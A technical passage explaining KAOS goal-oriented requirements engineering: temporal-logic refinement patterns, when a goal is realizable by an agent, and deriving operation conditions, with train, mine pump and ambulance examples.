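If Dom leaves out a relevant fact, a correct refinement can look wrong. In *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022), the goal is to visit a general type of location infinitely often, and the proposed refinement is to visit two particular locations infinitely often. The solver works only from the formulas, so it can't prove the refinement correct unless they state that the two locations are of the general type, even though this is obvious to a person.

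A false domain property is more dangerous, because it can make a bad refinement look correct. Van Lamsweerde's 2003 slides give the example of a domain property stating that a train is moving if and only if its measured speed is not zero. If Dom contains this statement, R and E2 entail the door goal, and the refinement passes all three checks with no expectation on the sensor. Suppose the sensor counts wheel rotations and the wheels lock on wet rails. The train slides with a measured speed of zero, and the controller may open the doors. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee the door goal for this train because one of its premises is false.

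In a later lecture, van Lamsweerde makes the accuracy of the measured speed a subgoal. This hardly changes the logic, because domain properties and subgoals are on the same side of ⊨, but it makes an agent responsible for the statement and brings the statement up for review. His procedure for finding obstacles goes through the requirements and expectations one by one, so it can miss a statement in Dom. His 2008 retrospective extends the search to "questionable" domain properties, but someone still has to identify which properties are questionable.

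When a solver returns a countermodel, the analyst can remove it either by adding a subgoal, for which some agent must take responsibility, or by adding a domain property that declares the countermodel impossible. The second option is tempting because it gives no agent a new responsibility. But the solver can't check whether the property is justified, so the analyst has to judge that from knowledge of trains, sensors and wet rails.

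## What are the formal refinement patterns, and why are they correct?

Goal models of different systems contain refinements with the same logical shape. For example, a library turns a request into a reservation and then a loan, and an ambulance service turns a call into a mobilized ambulance and then help at the scene. In 1996, Darimont and van Lamsweerde proposed proving each common shape correct once, with letters in place of particular conditions, and collecting the results in a catalogue. An analyst who finds a matching shape replaces the letters with conditions from the project and can rely on the existing proof.

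This works because the entailment holds whatever the letters stand for, provided that each letter stands for the same condition throughout. The analyst still needs to check each instance of a proved pattern for consistency and minimality. If the analyst substitutes one condition for two different letters, a subgoal may become a truism such as "T leads to T", which makes the subgoal unnecessary. If Dom makes one of the conditions impossible, the subgoals may be inconsistent with Dom.

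### Milestones

The simplest pattern puts an intermediate condition M, the milestone, between the current condition C and the target T:

```
Parent      C ⇒ ◊T
Subgoals    C ⇒ ◊M
            M ⇒ ◊T
```

If C always leads to M and M always leads to T, then C always leads to T. If C holds at any position i, the subgoal C ⇒ ◊M implies that M holds at some position j, at i or later. The subgoal M ⇒ ◊T then implies that T holds at some position k, at j or later. Since k is also at i or later, ◊T holds at i.

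For the ambulance service, C could be that the service has responded to a call, M that an ambulance is mobilized, and T that an ambulance is at the scene. M has to be the same condition in both subgoals. Suppose one subgoal ends when the dispatcher has sent the order, and the other begins when the crew has received it. If the radio message is lost, an ambulance may never reach the scene, even though neither the dispatcher nor the crew has violated a subgoal.

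The formulas allow the system to reach T without first passing through M. For example, an ambulance that happens to be driving past can reach the scene before the service mobilizes one. This meets the parent goal, but C ⇒ ◊M still requires a mobilization, so the subgoals are stronger than the parent goal. By contrast, in *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (2017), milestone refinement is a variant of AND-refinement in which the analyst also specifies the order in which the subgoals are achieved.

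### Cases

The case pattern splits C into situations that the system handles differently. The sign ∨ means "or".

```
Parent      C ⇒ ◊T
Subgoals    C ∧ D1 ⇒ ◊T
            C ∧ D2 ⇒ ◊T
Coverage    C ⇒ D1 ∨ D2
```

When C holds, coverage guarantees that D1 or D2 holds at the same position, and the subgoal for that case then leads to T. If both hold, either subgoal leads to T, so the proof still works when the cases overlap.

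Suppose the meeting scheduler has to tell everyone on the invitation list the date of a meeting. It tells staff through the office calendar and outside guests by email. A contractor who works in the building but has no calendar account and isn't listed as a guest falls into neither case, so the scheduler can meet both subgoals without telling the contractor the date. The analyst can avoid this by choosing D2 to be "not D1", here "everyone without a calendar account", so that the two cases cover everyone by logic alone.

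### Guard introduction

When no copy is free, the library refinement from earlier leads only to an available copy, not to a loan, so it is not a true case split, although it resembles one. The borrower may have withdrawn the request by the time a copy is back on the shelf. The refinement therefore also needs the condition that the request stays pending. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list such a condition, RequestPendingUntilUse, among assumptions that are too ideal because people change their minds.

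The pattern for this situation introduces a guard D, a condition that has to hold before T can follow:

```
Parent        C ⇒ ◊T
Step          C ∧ D ⇒ ◊T
Guard         C ⇒ ◊D
Persistence   C ⇒ C W T
```

In the meeting scheduler, C says that the organiser intends a person to attend a meeting. D says that the person is informed of the meeting and finds its date convenient, and T says that the person participates:

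```
Parent        Intended ⇒ ◊Participates
Step          Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊Participates
Guard         Intended ⇒ ◊(Informed ∧ Convenient)
Persistence   Intended ⇒ Intended W Participates
```

For the proof, take a position i at which C holds. By the definition of "unless", persistence leaves two possibilities:

1. T holds at i or later. Then ◊T holds at i and the proof is finished.
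2. T never holds from i on, and C holds forever. The guard subgoal gives a position j, at i or later, at which D holds. C still holds at j, so C ∧ D does too, and the step subgoal leads from there to T. This contradicts the supposition that T never holds, so this possibility cannot arise.

In his 2007 lecture, van Lamsweerde calls the pattern "case-driven" and derives the same result in eleven lines. The key step is a lemma he calls trivial: if D eventually holds and C always holds, then at some moment both hold. Without persistence, the subgoals don't guarantee that C and D ever hold at the same time.

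The following behaviour shows what happens without it. The organiser plans to invite Ana on Monday, drops her from the list on Tuesday, and forgets to remove her from the mailing that goes out the same day. Wednesday's state repeats forever.

| Day | Intended | Informed and convenient | Participates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | no | no |
| Tuesday | no | yes | no |
| Wednesday and after | no | yes | no |

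The guard subgoal holds, because Ana is an intended participant only on Monday, and the date is known and convenient to her on Tuesday. The step subgoal holds trivially, because she is never an intended participant at the same time as the date is known and convenient to her. The parent goal fails, because she is an intended participant on Monday but never participates.

People easily miss this gap because the step and guard subgoals together seem complete in English. Everyone the organiser wants will hear of a convenient date, and everyone wanted who hears of one will come. This wording suggests that a person wanted one day is still wanted the next, but the formulas don't guarantee this. The other two omissions are much easier to notice because without the guard subgoal nobody has to inform Ana, and without the step subgoal nobody has to ensure that she comes.

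The same gap can occur in the guard. An analyst might split it into "Ana is eventually informed" and "the date is eventually convenient". Both conditions can hold even if the date suits Ana on Tuesday but no longer does on Wednesday, when she hears of it. She is then never informed of a date while it is convenient. One condition has to stay true until the other becomes true, and the analyst should specify which in the model.

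The pattern's persistence subgoal is stronger than the proof requires. C only has to last until D holds, because from that moment the step subgoal guarantees T. The analyst could write C ⇒ C W (T ∨ (C ∧ D)) and still have a correct refinement. Ana would then have to stay on the list until she is informed of a convenient date, and the organiser could remove her afterwards without violating persistence. This weaker formula seems better to me when C is hard to keep true, but the shorter one is easier to read and explain.

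### Patterns for Maintain goals

For a Maintain goal of the form C ⇒ T, the corresponding refinements are simpler because everything happens at one tick.

| Refinement | Subgoals | Why C ⇒ T follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | C ⇒ M and M ⇒ T | At any tick with C, M holds, and so T holds |
| Cases | C ∧ D1 ⇒ T, C ∧ D2 ⇒ T and C ⇒ D1 ∨ D2 | At any tick with C, at least one case applies |
| Split target | C ⇒ T1 and C ⇒ T2, where T is T1 ∧ T2 | At any tick with C, both parts of T hold |

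The train-door proof chains several steps together. None of these refinements needs a persistence condition, because no time passes in which C could become false.

Goals with "unless" extend over time, and a milestone can divide the period:

```
Parent      C ⇒ T W N
Subgoals    C ⇒ T W M
            M ⇒ T W N
```

Suppose the doors must stay locked from departure unless the train has stopped at a platform. One subsystem might be responsible from departure to the edge of the station, and another from there to the stop. Here C is the departure, M is the arrival at the edge of the station, N is the stop, and T is the condition that the doors are locked. If M never occurs, T holds forever and the parent goal is satisfied. If M first occurs at position j, T holds at every position from the departure up to j, and from j on the second subgoal keeps T true unless N occurs.

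C ⇒ T W M does not require T at tick j, when M becomes true, so M ⇒ T W N has to cover that tick. If an analyst writes M ⇒ ○(T W N) to give the station subsystem one tick to react, the doors are free to unlock for one tick at the edge of the station while the train is still moving.

### Deadlines

Each "eventually" in these patterns can carry a deadline. For a milestone, the formulas become:

```
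Parent      C ⇒ ◊≤d T
Subgoals    C ⇒ ◊≤d1 M
            M ⇒ ◊≤d2 T
```

The pattern is correct only if d1 + d2 ≤ d. M comes at most d1 after C, and T comes at most d2 after M, so T comes at most d1 + d2 after C. If that sum exceeds d, a behaviour that takes the full d1 and then the full d2 meets each subgoal but misses the parent goal's deadline.

The ambulance goal allows three minutes, and van Lamsweerde and Letier refine it into three subgoals: someone files the incident, someone allocates an ambulance, and the allocated ambulance is mobilized. Suppose the service is choosing between two ways of dividing the 180 seconds:

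| Step | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| From response to filed incident | 60 s | 60 s |
| From filed incident to allocated ambulance | 75 s | 90 s |
| From allocated ambulance to mobilized ambulance | 45 s | 45 s |
| Latest mobilization | 180 s | 195 s |

Plan A is a correct refinement with no slack. Under plan B, an ambulance can be mobilized 15 seconds late even if everyone meets their own deadline. Plan B would be correct only if a domain property ruled out the slow combination, for example, if incidents that take long to file were always quick to allocate. If any step had no deadline, the parent goal could not have one either.

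In guard introduction, the deadlines are also added together. If the scheduler has 5 days to find a convenient date and inform Ana, and she participates at most 9 days after that, she participates within 14 days of the organiser's decision to invite her. Persistence is still necessary, because someone can remove her from the list during the first 5 days. In a case split, each case leads to T by itself, so the deadlines aren't added, and each deadline only has to be no longer than the parent goal's.

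### How analysts use the catalogue

An analyst who has only a parent goal can choose a pattern and turn its letters into questions. For the milestone pattern, the analyst asks what has to happen between C and T. For guard introduction, the analyst asks what T has to wait for, who brings that about, and what keeps C true in the meantime. People who know the domain can answer these questions in ordinary language without seeing a formula.

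Patterns can also help complete a partial refinement. Van Lamsweerde's lecture applies guard introduction to the train refinement in which FAUST found a gap. The refinement's first subgoal is that the signal eventually changes to "go", and its second is that a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. These match the pattern's guard and step subgoals, so the pattern supplies the missing persistence subgoal, that the train stays on its block until it moves to the next one. Pattern matching gives the missing formula without a search for a countermodel, but only if the catalogue has a matching pattern.

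The same incomplete refinement may fit several patterns, which exposes alternatives. In the lecture, a query about one partial refinement returns three possible subgoals, and the analyst then compares them using the system's non-functional goals. We can see why this comparison matters by starting from a single subgoal, that a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on, and completing it in three ways:

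| Added subgoals | How the railway would work |
|---|---|
| A train without a "go" signal also eventually moves on | Trains eventually pass signals at "stop" |
| Whenever a train is on the block, its signal shows "go" | Signals never hold a train back |
| The signal eventually changes to "go", and the train stays on its block until it moves to the next one | Trains wait their turn |

All three completions are correct refinements of the goal that the train makes progress. The top row is a case split, the middle row makes the guard true at all times, and the bottom row is guard introduction. The top two could send a train into an occupied block. A pattern applies to one parent goal at a time, so the analyst has to check the rest of the graph for this danger, where another goal forbids two trains on one block.

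### Who proved the patterns, and with what

Van Lamsweerde's lecture names STeP, the Stanford prover, as a tool for proving the patterns in the catalogue, and gives a proof of guard introduction that a person can check by hand.

The catalogue is open-ended, since any valid entailment between goals can become a pattern. In 2002, Letier and van Lamsweerde added patterns that guide refinement toward subgoals a single agent can handle. Their work on operations, *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, added another set, which was also verified with STeP. Obstacles have their own refinement patterns.

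Other researchers have expressed the patterns in Event-B, a language for describing a system as a set of events and adding detail step by step, with proofs at each step. Matoussi, Gervais and Laleau (2008) made an early attempt in *A First Attempt to Express KAOS Refinement Patterns with Event B*. *An Event-B formalization of KAOS goal refinement patterns* explains that a link to KAOS would bring the reasons for a system into formal development, which usually begins with a specification of what the system does.

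*SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* models each goal as an event with a guard, which is its starting condition, and a postcondition, which is its result. For an AND-refinement into two subgoals, the engineer proves that each subgoal's guard implies the parent's guard, and that the two postconditions together imply the parent's postcondition. For a milestone refinement, the engineer proves, among other things, that the earlier subgoal's guard implies the parent's guard and that the later subgoal's postcondition implies the parent's postcondition. These statements contain no temporal operators, so the proofs can use ordinary logic.

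The translation also loses some of the original meaning. An Event-B event may occur when its guard is true, but it doesn't have to, so the engineer needs a separate argument that T is eventually reached. Persistence also changes, because an Event-B variable keeps its value until some event changes it. Ana therefore stays on the invitation list unless the model contains an event that removes her. If the engineer forgets that event, persistence holds in the model even if the real organiser changes the list every day. The KAOS formulas allow any change they don't forbid, so the analyst has to state persistence explicitly.

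*Modeling Correct Safety Requirements Using KAOS and Event-B* (Traichaiyaporn, 2013) adapts the KAOS patterns into four patterns for Event-B, including versions of the milestone and case patterns. The thesis applies them to a powered sliding door, an automatic gate and an electric power-steering system, whose models have four, five and eight levels respectively. It concludes that the patterns can be used to analyse and elaborate safety requirements. One person designed the patterns and built all three models, so the thesis is better evidence that the patterns can express such systems than that other engineers would find them easy to use.

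### A valid pattern with a false condition

A correctly applied pattern can still rest on a false premise, as the train-door proof did on wet rails. Letier and van Lamsweerde refine the goal that a plane's reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, is enabled at the tick after the plane is moving on the runway:

```
Parent        MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled
Subgoal       WheelsTurning ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled
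Expectation   MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning
```

This is an instance of a pattern that replaces a condition an agent cannot observe with one that is supposed to be true at exactly the same times. The entailment is valid. The same pattern then replaces the turning of the wheels with a wheel-sensor pulse that the autopilot can observe.

On a wet runway, a plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. The sensor then correctly gives no pulse, and the autopilot can leave reverse thrust off without violating its requirement. Letier and van Lamsweerde themselves point out that the expectation is too strong for this reason.

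## When can a goal be handed to a single agent?

A goal is realizable by an agent if the agent can satisfy it alone, using only what the agent can observe and control, and without restricting behaviour more than the goal does. Refinement ends when every leaf goal in the graph has an agent that can realize it. The refinement of the reverse-thrust goal stops at the wheel-sensor pulse because the autopilot can observe that pulse but not the conditions in the earlier versions of the goal.

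### The definition

In 2002, Letier and van Lamsweerde made this precise. Each agent has an interface made up of the variables it monitors and the variables it controls. Several agents may monitor a variable, but only one may control it, so two agents can never set it to different values at once. The agent's possible behaviour is a transition system with two parts:

- Init contains the values that the controlled variables may have at the start.
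- Next gives, for every sequence of monitored and controlled values so far, the values that the agent may set at the next tick. There is always at least one option, so an agent can't avoid a violation by running out of moves.

RUN(agent) is the set of behaviours that this transition system allows, with all other variables free to change as they like. HIST(G) is the set of behaviours that the goal G admits. G is realizable by the agent if there is a transition system over the agent's variables for which

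RUN(agent) = HIST(G)

Take the mine's pump controller, which monitors a high-water signal and controls the pump switch. Its goal is that the switch is on at the tick after the signal is on:

HighWaterSignal = on ⇒ ○(PumpSwitch = on)

A suitable transition system lets the switch start in either position. If the signal is on at the latest tick, Next allows only "on" for the switch. Otherwise it allows both positions. The runs of this system are exactly the behaviours that satisfy the goal.

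### Why the two sets must be equal

Now replace the signal with the water itself:

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○(PumpSwitch = on)

The controller does not monitor the water level, but it could still guarantee this goal by keeping the pump on forever. Its runs would then be only some of the behaviours that the goal admits, leaving out, for example, every behaviour in which the mine is dry and the pump is off. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore count the goal as unrealizable by the controller. They contrast their definition with an older one for program specifications, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, which requires only that all the program's behaviours be permitted.

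With inclusion alone, the analyst could assign the goal to the controller and stop refining without recording that the design needs a water sensor. The controller would then meet the goal by never switching the pump off. Equality still allows this strategy, but the analyst has to make it explicit. If the mine's owners want a pump that never stops, the analyst can state that as a subgoal, which the controller can realize and other people can object to.

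The equality applies to what the agent could do, not to the controller that the engineers build. An agent responsible for several goals usually has to behave more strictly than any one of them requires. An actual assignment in KAOS needs only inclusion, which means that every run of the agent must satisfy each goal it is responsible for.

### Five causes and what to do about them

Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds, so analysts can check these conditions instead of trying every possible transition system, which would be impossible. They also gave refinement tactics for each condition.

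| Cause | Example | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot monitor a variable | Dispatching software does not observe where ambulances really are | Let the agent monitor it, or use a record or reading and make another agent keep it accurate |
| The agent cannot control a variable | Patient-monitoring software cannot bring a nurse to the bedside | Let the agent control it, or add a milestone: the software raises an alarm and the nurse responds |
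| The goal refers to the future | A crossing gate is open if no train will be in the crossing for the next d seconds | Anticipate the future condition from a present one, or weaken the timing |
| The goal is unsatisfiable in some conditions | A nearby ambulance is mobilized for every incident, even when none is free | Prevent those conditions, or make an exception for them |
| The goal has no deadline | A borrower eventually gets a copy of a book | Add a deadline, or replace "eventually" with "next" |

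The list of causes is complete. If none applies, the agent can observe or control everything in the goal, its response never depends on later events, some satisfactory response always exists, and any violation shows up in finite time. These conditions are enough to construct a suitable transition system from the goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde collected the tactics from published specifications and industrial projects, so that list is not complete.

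The tactics for unsatisfiable conditions differ in what other people must do. Preventing the shortage of ambulances creates the goal that an available ambulance is always within 11 minutes of every location. The dispatching software cannot add ambulances, so someone has to provide a large enough fleet and position it well. Making an exception requires nothing of anyone, but then no goal covers a person who calls when every ambulance is out. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend prevention for safety goals when the condition is intolerable.

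References to the future are the hardest cause of unrealizability to spot, partly because they include some references to the present. No agent can react to a monitored variable within the same time step, so a goal that requires this has what Letier and van Lamsweerde call a synchronization problem. In their example, a train controller has to keep the doors closed whenever the train is moving.

Read strictly, the requirement in the train-door proof has the same defect. It demands that the door state be "closed" at the very tick when the measured speed becomes nonzero. The controller can realize the version with a one-tick delay:

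measuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ ○(doorState = 'closed')

But this delay, like a two-second delay in closing the doors, invalidates the proof of the door goal unless the train waits for its doors to close before starting. A requirement can therefore pass every check on its refinement even though its agent cannot satisfy it.

### From a water level to a pump switch

The goal that the pump motor runs at the tick after the water is high involves two of the five causes, because the controller neither monitors the water nor controls the motor. One tactic introduces an accuracy goal, which ties a variable that the agent can monitor to one that it can't. A matching tactic introduces an actuation goal for the variable that the agent can't control. Together they produce this refinement:

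```
Parent        WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○(PumpMotor = on)
Accuracy      HighWaterSignal = on ⇔ WaterLevel ≥ High      (water sensor)
Requirement   HighWaterSignal = on ⇒ ○(PumpSwitch = on)     (pump controller)
Actuation     PumpMotor = on ⇔ PumpSwitch = on              (pump motor)
```

If the water is high at tick i, accuracy implies that the signal is on at i. The requirement then implies that the switch is on at i + 1, and actuation implies that the motor is on at i + 1. The requirement involves only the signal and the switch, so the controller can realize it.

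The accuracy and actuation goals are idealized, because a sensor can't report a level at the same tick the water reaches it. Letier and van Lamsweerde still treat a goal of this form as realizable when they assign the goal for the plane's wheel pulse to a sensor. Their catalogue has variants with tolerances and delays, which fit real devices better.

If each device has a delay of one tick, water that is high at tick i turns the signal on at i + 1, the switch at i + 2 and the motor at i + 3, two ticks later than the parent goal allows. The engineers can compensate by mounting the sensor lower. A sensor at 196 cm is low enough if a tick lasts one second, "high" means 200 cm, and the water never rises by more than 2 cm per second. Provided the water starts below the sensor, water at 200 cm was at 196 cm or higher two ticks earlier, so the motor starts in time.

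With this repair, the pump also runs at water levels between 196 and 200 cm, where the parent goal doesn't require it. The argument now depends on a domain property, the limit of 2 cm per second, which a burst from a flooded neighbouring shaft could violate.

Larger goals need several tactics applied in sequence. The dispatching software cannot realize the ambulance mobilization goal because it cannot monitor the real incident or the ambulances, it cannot control the crews, and sometimes no ambulance is near. Letier and van Lamsweerde introduce an incident form, an allocation order, a goal about availability and a record for each ambulance. The software's resulting goal involves only forms, records and orders. For every form, it must order an ambulance that is recorded as near and available, unless the records show none. A control assistant has to fill in the form correctly, and the crews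 have to act on the order. The goal of keeping the ambulance records accurate needs further refinement, and candidate agents include crews, radio operators and data terminals.

### A person, a device or a program

Often more than one agent could realize a goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde mention that either the pilot or the autopilot could enable reverse thrust. A pilot can presumably tell that the plane is moving on a wet runway even when its wheels are not turning, so assigning the goal to the pilot would not require the expectation about the wheels. But no pilot reacts within one tick, so the goal would need a longer deadline.

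KAOS records such options as alternative assignments in the agent model. Each option puts the boundary between the software and its environment in a different place. Moving a goal from the software to a person or device turns a requirement into an expectation, which the organisation has to meet through training, procedures or purchasing. In the meeting scheduler, for instance, van Lamsweerde considers having either the person who calls the meeting or the software resolve date conflicts.

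A goal can also be divided between a person and a program. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) analyses a nuclear plant's safety injection system, which responds to a loss of coolant. The software must turn injection on when the water pressure is low, except during normal start-up and cool-down. It can monitor the pressure but not the plant's phase. One solution is to have a human operator judge the phase and signal it with two buttons. The operator presses "block" when the plant enters start-up or cool-down and "reset" when it leaves, and the software overrides or enables injection accordingly.

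Realizability only determines which assignments are possible. To choose among them, analysts compare qualities such as speed, reliability and workload. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, compare three designs for a London ambulance service with 300 vehicles:

| | Paper-based | Call-taking and allocation automated | Mobilization automated too |
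|---|---|---|---|
| Mean call-taking time | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Mean allocation time | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean mobilization time | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to detect a failed mobilization | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Ambulance at the scene within 8 minutes | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes | 84% | 93% | 95% |

The government's targets were 50% within 8 minutes and 95% within 14, so only the most automated design meets them. However, the inputs are plausible but fictitious estimates. That design also takes longer to detect a failed mobilization, because dispatchers no longer talk to crews by radio, and the result assumes that ambulance records stay as accurate as they were on paper. In a less favourable case, 5% of ambulances recorded as available are not, 10% of available ones are recorded as unavailable, and 10% of mobilizations fail. The most automated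 design then falls to 45% and 90%, below what the partly automated one achieves with the original error rates. How much to automate therefore depends heavily on how well people and devices meet their expectations.

Reliability can also be a reason to assign two goals to different agents. In their mine pump model, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that one water sensor both triggered the pump and raised the alarm if the pump failed. The sensor could realize both goals, but a single fault in it would leave the miners with neither a running pump nor a warning.

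Analysts check realizability one goal at a time, so workload is a separate concern. A person may be able to meet each of a dozen goals but not have time for all of them. Van Lamsweerde shows a diagram, generated from an agent model, of everything assigned to one air traffic controller, who is overloaded. The formal definition of realizability does not capture this because an agent's interface lists what it can monitor but not how much it can attend to at once.

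Analysts who check one goal at a time can also miss a divergence between two goals of the same agent. The pump controller can realize the high-water goal and could realize a goal to switch the pump off at the tick after a methane signal comes on, but it cannot satisfy both when both signals are on.

### Being able to and doing it

A goal is realizable if a suitable transition system exists for it, but the definition does not imply that the agent follows that system. A water sensor that can report the level may corrode, and a programmer may implement the pump controller wrongly. Yu's objection also applies, since a person who can meet an expectation may have no interest in doing so.

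The operator of the nuclear plant can tell when start-up is over and can press "reset", so the expectation that they will do so is realizable. But operators forget, and injection would then stay overridden during a real loss of coolant. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore move part of the responsibility to the software. Normal start-up and cool-down never happen above a certain pressure, called "Permit", so the software enables injection automatically once the pressure rises past it. Below that pressure, the plant still depends on the operator remembering to press "reset".

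## How does a leaf goal become rules for operations?

The pump controller can realize its leaf goal, but the goal only defines which sequences of switch positions are acceptable. To implement it, a programmer has to write operations, such as one that switches the pump on. Operationalization means deriving conditions on operations that guarantee a leaf goal. For the pump, these conditions determine when the controller may operate the switch and when it must.

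### Five conditions on one operation

An operation in KAOS turns one state into the next, a single tick later. Its specification lists the variables it reads and those it may change. An activity that lasts longer, such as pumping out a shaft, needs one operation to start it, another to end it, and a goal to link the two. Letier and van Lamsweerde do all decomposition in the goal model and never split an operation into smaller ones.

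Up to five kinds of condition specify an operation. The examples come from van Lamsweerde's operation for opening train doors.

| Condition | Meaning | Opening the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Domain precondition (DomPre) | The state in which the operation can occur | The doors are closed |
| Domain postcondition (DomPost) | The state that the operation produces | The doors are open |
| Required precondition (ReqPre) | A permission: the agent may perform the operation only if this holds | The measured speed is zero; the train is at a platform |
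| Required trigger condition (ReqTrig) | An obligation: the agent must perform the operation if this and DomPre hold | The train has just stopped |
| Required postcondition (ReqPost) | Something more that must hold right after the operation | None |

A required postcondition would arise if some goal demanded, say, that a lamp above the doors is on whenever they have just opened.

The two domain conditions are descriptive and define what counts as opening the doors. The three required conditions are prescriptive, and each is labelled with the goal it serves. The speed condition serves the door goal, the platform condition serves safe entry and exit, and the trigger serves the goal of sparing passengers delay. If the railway gave up the delay goal, an engineer could delete the trigger without changing the other conditions. Van Lamsweerde also requires every operation to serve at least one leaf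 goal, which exposes features that nobody has justified.

Letier and van Lamsweerde give each condition an exact meaning in temporal logic. Write [op] for the statement that an agent is applying the operation at the current tick:

```
Operation                      [op] ⇔ DomPre ∧ ○DomPost
Required precondition R        [op] ⇒ R
Required trigger condition R   R ∧ DomPre ⇒ [op]
Required postcondition R       [op] ⇒ ○R
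```

An agent may perform an operation only when its required precondition holds, and must perform it when its trigger and domain precondition both hold. When several goals constrain the same operation, all of its required preconditions must hold before the agent may act, but any one of its triggers is enough to oblige the agent to act.

An agent can choose whether to perform an operation that is permitted but not obligatory. For example, if a train has stood at a platform for a minute with its doors closed, the controller may open them but doesn't have to. A running program must either open them or leave them closed, so someone must eventually decide which it does. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes an eager scheme, in which the agent acts as soon as it may, from a lazy one, in which it waits until it must.

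### Deriving the pump controller's conditions

The derivation starts from the pump controller's goal:

HighWaterSignal = on ⇒ ○(PumpSwitch = on)

Consider a tick at which the signal is on. If the switch is off, the controller has to turn it on, which calls for a trigger on SwitchPumpOn. If the switch is already on, the controller has to leave it on, which calls for a precondition on SwitchPumpOff:

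```
Operation SwitchPumpOn
  DomPre    PumpSwitch = off
  DomPost   PumpSwitch = on
  ReqTrig   HighWaterSignal = on

Operation SwitchPumpOff
  DomPre    PumpSwitch = on
  DomPost   PumpSwitch = off
  ReqPre    HighWaterSignal = off
```

The definitions above turn the two required conditions into formulas:

```
Trigger        HighWaterSignal = on ∧ PumpSwitch = off
               ⇒ PumpSwitch = off ∧ ○(PumpSwitch = on)

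Precondition   PumpSwitch = on ∧ ○(PumpSwitch = off)
               ⇒ HighWaterSignal = off
```

To prove that they guarantee the goal, take any tick i at which the signal is on.

1. If the switch is off at i, the trigger obliges the controller to apply SwitchPumpOn, so the switch is on at i + 1.
2. If the switch is on at i, suppose that it is off at i + 1. That change is an application of SwitchPumpOff, and the precondition then implies that the signal is off at i. But the signal is on at i, so the switch must still be on at i + 1.

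The switch is on at i + 1 in both cases, so the goal holds.

Now leave out the precondition. The following behaviour satisfies the trigger at every tick:

| Tick | High-water signal | Pump switch | Operation applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | SwitchPumpOn, because the trigger requires it |
| 1 | on | on | SwitchPumpOff, because nothing forbids it |
| 2 | on | off | SwitchPumpOn, because the trigger requires it |
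| 3 | on | on | SwitchPumpOff, because nothing forbids it |

The goal fails at tick 1 because the signal is on but the switch is off at tick 2. If the controller continues this way, the pump runs only half the time while the water is high. Letier and van Lamsweerde expect a first sketch to include the trigger but omit the precondition. The omission is natural because the goal is about having the pump on, and the missing condition belongs to the operation that turns it off.

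### What makes an operationalization correct

Correctness again has three parts, which have the same names as in goal refinement but slightly different definitions. R1, …, Rn are the required conditions, and [R1], …, [Rn] are their formulas.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Completeness | {[R1], …, [Rn]} ⊨ G |
| Consistency | {[R1], …, [Rn]} ⊭ false |
| Minimality | G ⊨ [R1] ∧ … ∧ [Rn] |

The premises here exclude Dom, because an agent may not rely on domain properties to realize its goal. Suppose an analyst believes that high water and methane never occur together in this mine, and gives SwitchPumpOn the trigger "high water and no methane". The trigger would be enough if the belief could be used as a premise. Since it can't, the operationalization is incomplete, and the analyst has to take the belief back to the goal model. There it can justify a weaker leaf goal for the controller,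 and it appears as a premise of a refinement, where other people can question it.

The Louvain group did not follow this definition strictly. Van Lamsweerde's lecture repeats the definition, which omits Dom, but its formula for checking an operationalization with a solver includes Dom. A solver using this formula could accept the analyst's trigger.

An operationalization is minimal if its conditions require no more than the goal does, whereas a refinement is minimal if every subgoal is necessary. The pump's conditions are minimal because any behaviour that satisfies the goal satisfies both formulas. The always-running pump, which failed the definition of realizability, also fails this one. Its conditions oblige the controller to switch the pump on at once and never permit the controller to switch it off. They are complete and consistent, but the goal doesn't entail them.

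However, a set can count as minimal even if it contains superfluous conditions. For example, a second trigger for "high water at night" adds nothing to the first, but the goal still entails it. Completeness and minimality together make the conditions logically equivalent to the goal, so a set that meets both criteria can be inconsistent only if no behaviour satisfies the goal.

### Adding operations without redoing the proofs

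The postcondition of SwitchPumpOn specifies only the position of the pump switch. A reader assumes that the alarm stays as it was, but that doesn't follow logically from the postcondition. The frame problem is how to make such assumptions explicit without listing everything that each operation leaves unchanged, which would take too long.

Some specification languages avoid it through a generative semantics, under which nothing changes unless an operation changes it. Statecharts, a notation for state machines, works this way. The drawback is that a proof about an unfinished model may no longer hold once operations are added. Suppose the pump model contains only SwitchPumpOn with its trigger. The switch can never go from on to off, because no operation does that, so the trigger alone provably guarantees the goal. That proof no longer holds when someone adds SwitchPumpOff for another goal.

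KAOS uses a pruning semantics, under which anything may change unless a condition forbids it. The trigger alone then fails to guarantee the goal from the start, and the analyst finds the gap before anyone adds the second operation. Two built-in rules, the frame axioms, deal with what stays the same:

1. An operation leaves unchanged every variable that its specification does not list as an output.
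2. Every change of state that fits an operation's domain pre- and postcondition counts as an application of that operation.

Under the first axiom, SwitchPumpOn cannot affect the alarm. The alarm may still change at the same tick through another operation, because operations can occur simultaneously. The model must allow this because two triggers may become true together, and each requires immediate action.

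The second axiom justifies the step in the pump proof from "the switch went off" to "the controller applied SwitchPumpOff". It also keeps the proof valid when engineers add operations later. Suppose an engineer adds ShutDownForMaintenance, which turns off the pump and a fan. Whenever it turns off a running pump, that change also counts as an application of SwitchPumpOff, so it needs the same permission. The new operation therefore cannot occur at high water while the pump is running. If the mine's owners want maintenance to be an exception, they have to change the goal.

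### Operationalization patterns

The pump derivation used nothing specific to pumps. Letier and van Lamsweerde generalize it into a pattern called Immediate Achieve, and have another, Bounded Achieve, for goals with a deadline:

```
Immediate Achieve   C ⇒ ○T
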